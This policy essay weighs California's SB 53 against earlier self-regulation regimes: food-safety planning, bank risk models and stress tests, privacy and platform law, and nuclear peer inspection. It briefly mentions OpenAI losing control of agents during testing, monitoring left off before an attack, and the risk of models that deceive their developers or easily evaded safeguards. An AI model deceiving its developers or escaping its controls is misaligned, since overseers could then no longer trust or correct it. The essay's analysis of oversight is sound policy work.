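Warning labels are another possible explanation. Buzby and Crutchfield report in *New Juice Regulations Underway* that the government had already finalized a rule in July 1998 requiring labels on untreated juice. The labels affected only juice, so the comparison group can't cancel out their effect. But they arrived near the start of the data and were probably in use for most of the years before the HACCP rule, so they would distort the result mainly if people took several years to pay attention to them.

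The evidence on meat and poultry is more mixed. Food Safety News' *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (2012) describes a study in which researchers compared food poisoning before and after the meat rule and concluded that the rule had prevented many *Salmonella* infections. Earlier studies had found that the share of chickens carrying *Salmonella* fell by more than half. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the rule's effect from the effects of everything else that changed, including how people cook.

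Critics of stricter standards drew the opposite conclusion from similar figures. They argued that *Salmonella* on chickens had fallen by about 60% with no change in the overall rate of human infection, according to WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness*. FSIS replied that people also catch *Salmonella* from other foods, so a rise in those cases could hide a fall in cases from chicken. The reply is reasonable, but it also means that the overall infection rate can't show that the rule worked. Despite plenty of data and a large improvement inside the plants, it was still unclear how much safer the public was.

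A Department of Agriculture study, *The Interplay of Regulation and Marketing Incentives in Providing Food Safety*, tried to separate the effect of regulation from the effect of actions managers chose to take themselves. It measured the share of samples from each plant that tested positive for *Salmonella*. On average, regulation of how plants operate accounted for about a third of the reduction in that share, and managers' own actions for about two-thirds. But in about a quarter of plants, regulation accounted for at least half of the plant's control over contamination, and in some it accounted for all of it.

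If AI companies respond in the same way, SB 53 would matter most at developers that had done little and least at those that already had the best frameworks. So far, the larger effect on developers that had done little looks doubtful, because xAI has loosened its framework since the law took effect.

### How much did planning itself contribute?

Besides requiring plans, FSIS's meat rule made plants test for a common form of *E. coli* and set standards for *Salmonella* that many of them had to meet. The results would show if a plant's meat kept failing despite an excellent plan. We therefore can't tell from the food studies how much planning contributed and how much the tests and standards did. The standards had difficulties too, and Consumer Federation of America (2015) argues that a court case involving a company called Supreme Beef weakened the agency's power to enforce its rules.

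Bennear's study is a better test of planning by itself, because the state laws set neither the method nor the result. But all the plants she studied were already reporting their releases to a database that neighbors, journalists and regulators could check. Her result shows what planning adds to public reporting, but it doesn't show that planning would work without it. AI has no equivalent database. Californians can read a developer's framework, but they can't look up how often its models got around their safeguards last year.

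Stavins and Miller describe a model that Bennear's project used to identify when planning rules are likely to be cheaper than other kinds. The conditions, such as large differences between companies and a risk that is hard to measure, all fit frontier AI. But the model assumes that planning rules work, and the best evidence that they do comes from pollution, which is measurable. The theoretical case for planning rules is therefore strongest for risks that are hard to measure, where it is also hardest to test whether the rules work.

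Food poisoning is also common enough for an improvement to show up in statistics. In the 1990s, federal agencies estimated that germs in food made 6 million to 33 million Americans ill each year, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. By contrast, if a law cut the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of getting through ten years without one would rise from about 90% to 95%. Most likely there would be no catastrophe with or without the law, so nobody could tell from the record whether it had helped.

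Researchers could count lesser failures instead of catastrophes, as food inspectors count contaminated chickens. They might, for example, count the times OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. But FSIS can take its own samples from a meat plant, while California has to rely on AI companies to notice and disclose their own failures.

These studies also suggest that planning is more likely to prompt small fixes than large changes. Coglianese and Nash report that many participants in their discussion expected the biggest environmental improvements to require large investments or a different business strategy. They doubted that planning rules alone could bring those about, and thought governments would need to prescribe technology or set strict limits. For example, a factory will fix a leaking lid it discovers, but it may not act on a plan that calls for replacing its whole production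 line.

For an AI company, the equivalent of the lid might be the monitoring software that OpenAI hadn't switched on before the Hugging Face attack. Using it would have cost far less than pausing a training run. It is discouraging that SB 53 didn't lead OpenAI to use it, because firms that have to plan for their own risks ought to find cheap precautions they had overlooked.

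## What happened when banks had to measure and govern their own risk?

Banks can lose enormous sums in rare events, and since the 1990s international rules have let the largest banks use their own models to estimate part of this risk. The estimates help determine how much capital each bank must hold to absorb losses, and supervisors check the models. This makes banking the closest precedent for laws that let AI developers assess their own catastrophic risks.

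The models did badly where a low estimate saved the bank money. German banks understated how often borrowers would default, and some of the world's biggest banks understated their trading risk most when they were short of capital. The evidence on giving risk managers authority within the bank is more encouraging, though less certain. American banks with powerful risk officers and active risk committees fared better in the 2008 crisis.

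### How a low estimate saves money

Banks lend mostly borrowed money, much of it from depositors. The rest, called capital, comes from shareholders and absorbs losses first. If it runs out, depositors or taxpayers may have to cover the remaining losses. Shareholders usually prefer to put in less capital, because each dollar of it can then support more lending.

The minimum comes from the Basel agreements, which bank regulators negotiate internationally. The first, in 1988, sorted loans into a few broad categories. A typical €100 million business loan needed €8 million of capital, whether the borrower was a healthy carmaker or a struggling restaurant chain. Critics objected that this encouraged banks to pick the riskier borrower, who paid more interest.

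Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let a bank estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A formula turns the estimate into a "risk weight", and the bank needs capital equal to 8% of the loan multiplied by that weight. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) shows how a small change in the estimate affects the capital required. For an unsecured €100 million loan with an estimated default rate of 0.54%, the risk weight is 76% and the bank needs about €6.1 million. If it estimates 0.38% instead, the weight falls to 65% and the bank needs €5.2 million. On €50 billion of similar loans, the lower estimate would free about €450 million.

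Regulators anticipated some of this temptation. A German bank had to use a model internally for at least three years before a supervisor would approve it for setting capital, and then had to compare the model's estimates with actual defaults every year.

### What German banks reported

Supervisors couldn't approve every model at once, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new system and others still waiting. Banks submitted default estimates for both groups, but only the estimates for loans under the new system affected how much capital the bank had to hold. Behn and colleagues compared the two groups at the 45 German banks that adopted internal models.

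| Loans at the same 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate sets capital | Estimate doesn't set capital yet |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate charged | 8.8% | 7.9% |

When banks' risk estimates determined how much capital they had to hold, the estimates were too low in every year, through both a recession and a recovery. Estimates that didn't affect capital were about right or slightly too high. When two banks lent to the same company in the same year, the bank whose estimate affected its capital requirement put the chance of default 22% to 29% lower than the other bank did.

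The banks charged higher interest rates on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew about the risk. This evidence is weaker than the rest because Behn and colleagues had to work out the rates from repayment schedules and company accounts, and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

The errors were largest where they reduced required capital the most. For very safe borrowers, even a slightly lower estimate of default risk cuts required capital a lot. In the safest quarter of loans, banks predicted that 0.06% of borrowers would default, and 0.53% did. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same borrower. If the capital formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76% more than they had to hold.

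This could have happened without anyone falsifying a number. Estimates for existing loans didn't drop when the new system began to cover them; a supervisor might have noticed if they had. The problem was worst in new loans. A loan officer may know, for example, that a company's best customer is about to leave, and not enter that in the model.

The interest rates these banks charged are evidence against honest optimism as the explanation for their low risk estimates. If five banks honestly assess a company and the most optimistic one wins its business, the winner will tend to underestimate the risk. But an optimistic bank should also offer a lower interest rate, and these banks charged higher ones.

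Supervisors failed to catch this even though they had approved every model. They examined the models one at a time, so they had few defaults to judge each one by, and they didn't see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues doubt that models written by supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks would have adjusted their behavior to those too.

### Trading losses

Banks also use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold against trading in shares, bonds and currencies. A bank reports its "value at risk", the daily loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Regulators scale this up to ten days and multiply it by at least three. A bank that reports $40 million instead of $50 million therefore lowers its minimum capital from about $474 million to about $379 million.

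This estimate is easier to check than a default rate. If losses exceed the reported figure on far more than two or three days a year, the figure was too low. Regulators count these breaches, and a bank with five or more in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier, up to four.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted the breaches at 16 large American, Canadian and European commercial banks from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 per quarter. The banks averaged 0.54 over the whole period, close to the expected rate, but they averaged 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 1.52 during the crisis years of 2007–2009.

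Markets were so volatile in those years that even models built in good faith would have failed. But breaches also depended on how much a bank needed to save capital. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation (a typical-sized swing), it had 1.17 more breaches the next quarter, after accounting for market-wide shocks and lasting differences between banks. A riskier portfolio can't easily explain this, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher risk figure, not have losses exceed that figure more often.

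Begley and colleagues also compared banks on either side of the five-breach line. Those just above it had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as those just below. A bank above the line has already drawn much of the extra scrutiny, so it has less to lose from another breach. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, since a bank that has just had five breaches may also have a worse model.

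A bank can lower its reported risk without breaking a rule. It can choose how to simulate the market and how many years of past prices to use, and leaving out a turbulent year lowers the estimate. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with little capital tended to choose less conservative methods. Risk in one part of a bank can also give it a reason to underreport risk in another. *A Comprehensive View on Risk Reporting*, which uses supervisors' data, found that banks with more trading risk reported lower risk on their loans, especially when capital was tight.

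### Did powerful risk officers help?

A good risk estimate doesn't help a bank if its traders can ignore it. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tried to measure whether anyone at a bank could stop traders from doing so. They used the public filings of 72 American banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007, to score each group for each year from 1994 to 2009.

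The index combines six facts. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer ranked as an executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether any independent member had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than average.

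Having a chief risk officer couldn't explain much of the difference between banking groups by the time of the crisis, because all of them had one by 2008, up from 40% in 1994. The officers' rank and the risk committees' expertise varied much more. Even in 2009, fewer than half of the groups had a risk officer among their five best-paid people. In about 69% of the yearly observations across the whole period, there was no independent risk committee member with financial experience.

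Groups with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. Their shares also fell less on their worst days. From 1995 to 2010, a typical group's shares lost an average of 4.7% on the worst 5% of days in a year. When a group raised its score by one standard deviation, that loss was about 13% smaller the next year, or roughly 4.1%. Simpler comparisons between groups showed a reduction of about 5%.

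Cautious managers might both appoint a strong risk officer and avoid dangerous investments, in which case the officer gets credit for the managers' caution. Some evidence supports this. Banking groups that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in later years, and they didn't strengthen it more than other groups did. If a bank's attitude to risk is that slow to change, forcing a reckless bank to hire a risk officer may achieve little.

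Ellul and Yerramilli tried several ways around this problem. In one, they compared each group with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference in culture. In another, they predicted a group's score from the changes that other groups of similar size had made after the Russian crisis, since those changes shouldn't reflect the group's own appetite for risk. They found the link both times, but they still consider it very difficult to separate the effect of strong risk management from that of a bank's changing attitude to risk.

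The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made part of this structure compulsory. Under the Act, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had to require large publicly traded banking groups to have a risk committee on the board. The committee had to include independent directors and at least one expert who had managed risk at large, complex firms. Under the Federal Reserve's 2014 rules, the biggest groups also need a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive. SB 53 does not require AI companies to have a comparable committee or officer.

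The duty didn't ensure that the arrangement worked. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, and it failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds.

### When the regulator sets the test

Stress tests give banks less choice. The Federal Reserve designs a hypothetical severe recession, with high unemployment and falling house prices, and uses its own models to estimate how much each large bank would lose. If a bank's capital falls in the test from 12% of its risk-weighted assets to 8.5%, the bank must hold a buffer of 3.5 percentage points on top of the 4.5% minimum, leaving aside dividends and surcharges for the largest banks. If its actual capital then drops below 8%, the rules automatically limit its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

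Regulators have also used this power against poor internal planning. In 2014, the Federal Reserve blocked Citigroup from raising its dividend and expanding its buybacks. The bank had enough capital to pass, but officials found weaknesses in how it projected its own losses. Blocking a dividend increase gives a bank a stronger incentive to assess risk properly than fining it for a missing document, because shareholders notice at once. The Federal Reserve has since stopped blocking payouts on these grounds.

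Stress tests seem to have made banks more cautious. In "Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests" (2018), Acharya, Berger and Roman found that tested banks lent less, particularly to riskier borrowers. Some of those borrowers may have gone to lenders the tests didn't cover.

Banks also learned what to expect from the Federal Reserve's stress tests. In "Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?" (2015), Glasserman and Tangirala found that banks' projected losses in 2013 were almost perfectly correlated with those in 2014. A bank that can predict its result can prepare for the test without becoming safer in other ways. Cornett, Minnick and colleagues found signs of this in "An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests" (2020). Tested banks raised their capital more than other banks did in the quarter when a test began, then reversed the increase.

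A shared scenario can also miss the real danger. The 2022 stress test assumed that short-term interest rates would stay near zero, but they rose sharply that year. Banks that owned bonds had large paper losses. *Underwater* (Fuster, Paligorova and Vickery, 2026) found that banks rarely sold those bonds, and were especially reluctant to sell at a loss if their regulatory capital ignored paper losses. These banks were keeping the losses out of their regulatory capital.

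The Federal Reserve is now making the tests more open. In September 2026 it voted 6–1 to seek public comment on the scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Banks had sued for more transparency. Inviting comment on the scenarios and models could well expose bad models, but it also gives banks more time to rearrange their investments to suit the test. Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against, warned that the changes would weaken the tests and make banks less resilient (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report). All the large banks had passed that year's test, and their payouts to shareholders then broke the record set in 2019.

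### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI developer that chooses its own capability tests is in much the same position as a bank that chooses which years of market data to use. The developer can give the model fewer attempts at a task, or weaker tools, and get a lower score without reporting anything false. It may then avoid expensive safeguards or a delay. OpenAI faced a similar choice over GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy.

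The German interest rates suggest that one way to catch a low risk estimate is to compare it with a figure the company produced for another purpose. If a developer tells customers that its model can work alone for two days but tells California that the model lacks long-range autonomy, the developer needs to explain the discrepancy.

Banks could compare their predictions with thousands of defaults and with daily trading results, but AI developers have no such record of catastrophes. Even the banks' data covered mostly ordinary losses, and their trading models performed worst during the crisis.

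Supervision is also much weaker in AI than in banking. German officials had to approve a bank's model before it could affect capital, and they still missed the problem. In California, no official approves a developer's tests or thresholds.

The incentives also differ, partly in ways that give AI companies less reason to understate risk. A low default estimate reduced the capital a bank had to hold through a fixed formula, whereas OpenAI's legal framework sets no fixed response to a high score, so the benefit of a low score is less automatic. A developer can also impress customers by announcing that its model is dangerously good at hacking, while a bank gains nothing by announcing that its borrowers will default. OpenAI did give GPT-6 Astra its highest cybersecurity rating. The temptation to report low numbers is probably stronger for risks that don't appeal to customers, such as a model that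 deceives its developer or a safeguard that is easy to get around.

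## Did privacy and platform law change how technology companies build products?

Google, Meta and Microsoft faced demanding privacy laws years before any law mentioned catastrophic risk from AI. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires all three to assess each year how some of their services could harm society. Some of the companies now writing safety frameworks therefore already have experience with similar rules.

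Privacy officers at leading companies told researchers that their work extended to product design, but many engineers said they had barely heard from them. The clearest case of a law changing a product involves the Digital Services Act. TikTok launched a feature without a risk assessment and withdrew it only after European officials threatened to suspend it under the Act.

### What the privacy officers described

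Many large companies employ a chief privacy officer, who is responsible for how they handle personal data. In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed American privacy officers whom their peers had named as leaders in the field. American privacy law looked weak on paper because there was no general federal statute, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) mostly relied on its power to stop "unfair or deceptive" practices.

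The officers nevertheless treated the law as a minimum. According to the summary in Waldman (2018), *Designing Without Privacy*, they described themselves as stewards of their customers' data and asked what those customers would expect. Some placed privacy staff inside business units, and others set up checkpoints during design where product teams had to answer a set of questions.

Bamberger and Mulligan later extended the research to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. They also spoke to engineers, lawyers, advocates and regulators, Bamberger said in IAPP's *Bamberger, Mulligan talk ‘Privacy on the Ground’* (2016). After almost 100 interviews, they reported in *Why Are German and U.S. Practices so Similar* that privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States, which have very different privacy laws.

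In *Privacy on the Ground* (2024, first published in 2015), Bamberger and Mulligan found the strongest privacy management in the two countries with more ambiguous rules. In France and Spain, where the rules were more specific, companies tended to focus on compliance procedures.

A broad law can influence product design more than a detailed one. If a law requires a set list of forms, a clerk can fill them in after the engineers have finished. But when a law bans unfair practices and an active regulator decides case by case what is unfair, executives need someone who can predict, before a product goes on sale, how the regulator will see it, and that person has a reason to attend design meetings.

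### What the engineers described

The privacy officers who write a company's policies don't usually write its software. In 2016 and 2017, Waldman, a legal scholar and sociologist, interviewed nearly 80 engineers, programmers and designers who had worked at companies ranging from Google and Facebook to small startups.

Many of the engineers thought privacy meant telling users what would happen to their data, or simply encrypting it. Eleven remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, in one case during a five-minute talk. Several had never met anyone from a privacy team, and many didn't know of any checklist or assessment that might have helped them. Teams of engineers usually settled privacy questions by intuition.

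Google created a privacy team in 2010, after several privacy failures. Former employees told Waldman that the team reviewed products at the end of the design process and mainly asked whether anyone could hack them. One remembered a manager announcing that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". The same person said the team hadn't stopped the engineers from doing their work.

Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, interviewed privacy professionals and businesses that sell compliance services, and found that companies were buying templates, checklists and software to produce the records a law required. This moved compliance work to vendors and specialist staff, so engineers could carry on much as before.

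Companies also often changed what "risk" meant when they put privacy law into practice. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, requires companies to do an assessment before they use personal data in ways that could seriously harm people. The lawyers whom Waldman met at industry conferences knew that the law was about risks to individuals, but they said company programs often managed the risk of fines, lawsuits and bad publicity instead. Under SB 53, an AI company could similarly spend its effort on avoiding a lawsuit by the state.

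Even outside assessments could rely on the company's own statements. A settlement with the FTC required Google to obtain an outside assessment roughly every two years. Waldman found that the evidence for Google's compliance in the public version of the first report consisted of statements by Google.

### Can both accounts be right?

| | Bamberger and Mulligan | Waldman, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | Almost 100, including privacy officers and regulators | Nearly 80 engineers and designers, plus 14 outside lawyers |
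| How the researchers found them | Peers named the American officers as leaders | About a third through other interviewees; some at technology conferences |
| Countries | United States, Germany, France, Spain, United Kingdom | United States |
| Main finding | Some companies built privacy into product design | Privacy policies often failed to reach designers |

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, because a privacy officer can write a good policy that most engineers at the company have never read. The privacy officers and engineers also came from different kinds of companies. By Waldman's count, the research on privacy officers drew on nine leading professionals at multinational corporations, whereas the engineers included people from startups with no privacy program.

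Officers have a reason to describe their programs favorably. Engineers see only part of a company and may never learn that executives dropped an invasive feature before it reached their team. But I would trust the engineers more on whether a policy changed daily design work, because they did that work.

The law at the time explains some of what they said. Waldman interviewed them before the GDPR took effect, when American law mostly required companies to tell users what they did with data. Engineers who equated privacy with notice had understood their legal duties fairly well. One law-firm partner said, "Privacy is whatever the law says it is." The interviews are good evidence that weak legal duties produce weak privacy practices, but much weaker evidence about the effects of demanding duties.

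Waldman also found that companies that had faced strong regulatory intervention did better at making privacy part of design. This supports Bamberger and Mulligan's view that active regulators are valuable. SB 53 is vague, like the American and German privacy laws, but California has no official who regularly questions AI companies about their models.

Other scholars have taken up parts of both positions. A review on Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss each other's work, describes Waldman's later book as showing how companies limit the influence of well-meaning privacy staff. Daniel Solove, a privacy-law scholar, wrote on the TeachPrivacy blog that many privacy laws and programs were generally a good thing despite their significant shortcomings.

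None of these interview studies measured products before and after a law. "Privacy and Market Concentration" (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) came closer by tracking the outside technology services, such as advertising and analytics tools, that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites cut their use of these services by 15% for visitors in the EU. The law evidently changed what the websites ran, but by the end of 2018 their use of the services had returned to its earlier level.

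Researchers who study AI companies through interviews need to speak to the people who run the tests as well as those who oversee safety. Someone who had interviewed only OpenAI's safety committee before the Hugging Face attack would probably have heard about a careful process, but the people running the tests could have told them that the monitoring was off.

### What studies of AI teams add

Since about 2018, researchers have also studied "responsible AI" work, which covers matters such as whether a hiring program treats women fairly or a bank can explain why its software refused a loan. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of the people who do this work. (Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing.)

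Regulation helped these employees get money and staff. They could tell managers that the company needed their work to operate in a regulated market, which was more persuasive than one team's ethical concerns. This argument worked best in companies that already had strong legal and compliance departments. This is the closest evidence for the idea that a rule gives more influence to employees who already want more caution.

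A law could influence companies before it applied. Companies wrote internal policies, created specialist jobs and set aside resources because they expected regulation, including the EU AI Act. Frontier developers may have done the same before SB 53 took effect.

The same review contains plenty of evidence that the extra resources were limited. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies often gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Staff complained of small teams and short deadlines, and some feared that their reviews were becoming a formality. In finance, healthcare and hiring, where discrimination and privacy laws already applied, companies often listed fairness testing as a formal requirement without assigning anyone qualified to do it.

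Deng and colleagues describe progress. In older studies, a developer might find a bias by accident or raise it in casual conversation. Studies published since 2023 more often describe regular testing, and some employees' performance targets now include documentation. However, customers were also asking for some of this work. For example, developers gave higher priority to explaining an AI system's decisions when paying customers wanted explanations. Customers have less reason to press developers about catastrophic risk.

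Germany's tradition of works councils, which represent employees inside companies, may also help explain why its privacy officers are strong. According to one of the reviewed studies, this tradition helped establish ethical rules for AI. If German companies were already used to internal challenge, vague privacy law may explain less of the officers' strength.

Most of the 161 studies concern fairness, privacy and transparency rather than catastrophic risk, so they provide limited evidence about frontier developers. A bank can compare how often its software rejects men and women and correct the difference the next month, but a developer can't check for catastrophic risk this way. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where working conditions may be different.

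The methods are also weak for judging cause and effect. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants each, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. An employee who says her team got a larger budget because of a law may well be right, but she can't observe what the company would have done without the law, or tell from the budget whether the product became safer.

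Survey figures in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* fit the view that laws get companies' attention. The table shows the share of organizations that said each factor influenced their responsible AI practices.

| Influence | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 65% | 60% |
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI | Not listed | 36% |
| AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, a US standards agency | Not listed | 33% |
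| No regulatory influence | 17% | 12% |

The GDPR comes first among the named influences although it is about personal data, probably because it already applied to so many companies and carried large fines. The other two are voluntary, so companies respond to more than the threat of punishment. But "influence" could range from a new paragraph in a policy to a cancelled product. Stanford HAI also reports that the share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%, though this measures only whether a policy exists.

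### Europe's yearly risk assessments

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X. Article 34 requires each of them to assess its "systemic risks" at least once a year. These cover the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children and people's well-being.

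The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to examine their own design as well as what users post. TikTok, for example, must consider whether its recommendation system could harm teenagers who watch late at night. Article 35 requires platforms to reduce the risks they find. The Act also requires a head of compliance who is independent of the business side and reports directly to top management, a stronger position than any that SB 53 creates. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, compared with 3% for AI developers under the EU AI Act.

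The first platforms had to complete their assessments in 2023, and most of the assessments became public in November 2024. In many of them, the platform rated each risk by likelihood and severity, listed its existing safeguards, and estimated how much risk remained. A coalition of civil-society groups that analyzed the reports in March 2025 complained that the platforms concentrated on harmful posts and gave too little attention to their own design, such as their recommendation systems. It also found too little data to judge whether the safeguards worked.

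Each platform must also pay for a yearly independent audit. Several received a negative overall opinion in the first round, but these opinions are weak evidence about the quality of risk assessment. The audits cover many other duties, and under the Commission's audit rules, failing one duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative. A platform could therefore fail because of a defect in its advertising archive, even if its risk assessment was good.

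The TikTok case began in April 2024, when the company launched the TikTok Lite app in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. The Act requires a platform to complete a risk assessment before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on its risks. The European Commission asked for TikTok's assessment, didn't receive it on time, and on April 22 opened an investigation and threatened to suspend the rewards program. Two days later, TikTok suspended the program. In August, it made a legally binding commitment to withdraw the program from the EU permanently.

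In this case, a specific legal duty led TikTok to remove a feature. But the duty alone did not get the company to send officials an assessment before launching the feature, even though the Act had applied to it for more than seven months. The EU's AI Code also requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, so officials could ask an AI developer whether it finished the assessment before release.

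Challenging the quality of an assessment has been slower and harder. In July 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that the shopping platform Temu had relied on general information about its industry instead of studying its own marketplace. Test purchases had suggested that shoppers were very likely to come across illegal products, including unsafe baby toys. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok hadn't properly assessed how features such as endless scrolling could harm users. TikTok rejected this finding. In both cases, officials had compared the company's assessment with evidence about the product.

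In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act. It fined X €120 million for misleading users with its paid blue checkmarks, for the poor quality of its advertising archive and for restricting researchers' access to data. The fine wasn't for failures in risk assessment.

X was also the first large test of how the Act applies to a frontier developer's model. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding features of the chatbot Grok to its platform. People had used Grok to make sexualized images of real women and children. Grok's developer, xAI, was by then part of the same company as X. The Commission could therefore question a frontier developer's release decision under platform law about six months before it gained the power to fine such companies under the AI Act.

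## What happened in industries where one failure can be a disaster?

Nuclear plants, oil platforms and airliners rarely have disasters, so a company can go for years without finding out that its precautions don't work. AI developers are in the same position. Several of the companies behind the most famous accidents had complied with the rules of the time, or had at least filed the required documents.

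American nuclear plants became much safer after 1979, when plant owners began inspecting one another while the government kept the power to shut plants down. North Sea oil operators probably improved after 1988 too. But American officials gave one nuclear plant good ratings while acid ate through its reactor's lid. A British military aircraft caught fire, killing fourteen people, after its owner had accepted a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the aircraft was acceptably safe to fly.

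### Three Mile Island and the peer inspectors

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. A light in the control room made the operators think the valve had closed. Other instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted, but nobody died.

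Before the accident, the Three Mile Island nuclear plant operated under a large body of federal rules, mostly about equipment. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that the utilities and their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had come to treat meeting the regulations as the same as being safe. They had prepared for large pipes to break but had given little thought to how operators would handle a small fault. The presidential commission recommended strict federal standards but warned that merely meeting them "does not guarantee safety". It also wanted the industry to police itself and each company to have a separate safety group that reported to senior management.

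In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar reactor, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, so it wasn't damaged. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer wrote memos urging the company to alert other plants, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

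Two months after Kemeny reported, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. By 2011, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the presidential commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, INPO was sending a team of about 20 people to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites for two weeks every two years. About a third of each team were employees of other utilities who had come just for that inspection. The teams watched the staff at work and tested operators in a simulator. INPO avoided checklists because it thought they would encourage people to tick boxes.

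INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. The public never saw the grades, but once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives privately and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot.

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on more than a hundred interviews to explain why nuclear executives cared how other utilities ran their plants. Before 1979, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". The accident at Three Mile Island then damaged all of them, and another accident anywhere might have finished the industry, so a badly run plant in Pennsylvania now threatened an owner in Georgia. Rees also thought the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) depended on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose power to close a plant gave weight to INPO's criticism.

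The utilities also had financial incentives. Their mutual insurer could see INPO's grades and charged well-rated plants less. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, the insurer would have quickly considered ending the coverage of any utility that left INPO.

### How much did peer pressure do at Peach Bottom?

The best-known example of INPO's influence is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where operators slept on duty. In 1988, INPO criticized the owner, Philadelphia Electric, so harshly that several top executives eventually lost their jobs. *Changing Business as Usual* presents this as the moment the industry learned INPO had power.

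A confidential letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, suggests that peer pressure worked more slowly. Philadelphia Electric's management sent the letter to the NRC with a covering note by Austin (1988). Pate wrote that INPO had found clear evidence of decline at the Peach Bottom plant in December 1984 and gave it a grade of 5 a year later. A plant given a 5 in 2010 would have been shut down, but Peach Bottom kept running. INPO inspected it again in late 1986 and improved its grade to 4.

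INPO evidently didn't know how bad the night shifts were. The owner later reported allegations that nearly every control-room operator had been inattentive or asleep at some point in the months before March 1987. Some had played video games. The owner had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The engineers reported the problem to the owner's managers, who failed to fix it, and then to the NRC, which closed the plant on March 31, 1987.

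For more than two years, INPO's criticism did not fix the problems at Peach Bottom. It became much more effective after the NRC had closed the plant and Pate had asked the company to show his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. The NRC also imposed the largest fine it had ever imposed on a utility (NRC 1988).

Pate criticized the company's recovery plan for adding many layers of independent assessment, which the company included partly because it thought the NRC wanted them. He accepted that some were necessary but thought that so many would undermine the managers who ran the plant. He wanted the company to replace senior people who had ignored the problems for years.

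### Good figures and a hole in a reactor

The nuclear industry's safety figures improved greatly. NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* (2009) reports that the average plant had almost 2.5 events with serious safety implications in 1985 and 0.1 in 2007. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from more than 500 a year to about 50, and workers' total radiation dose fell by more than 80%. The improvement seems to have lasted. NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* reports that the number of significant events has been almost zero for more than 25 years. An unofficial tally, NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, lists 464 automatic shutdowns since 2011, or about 30 a year.

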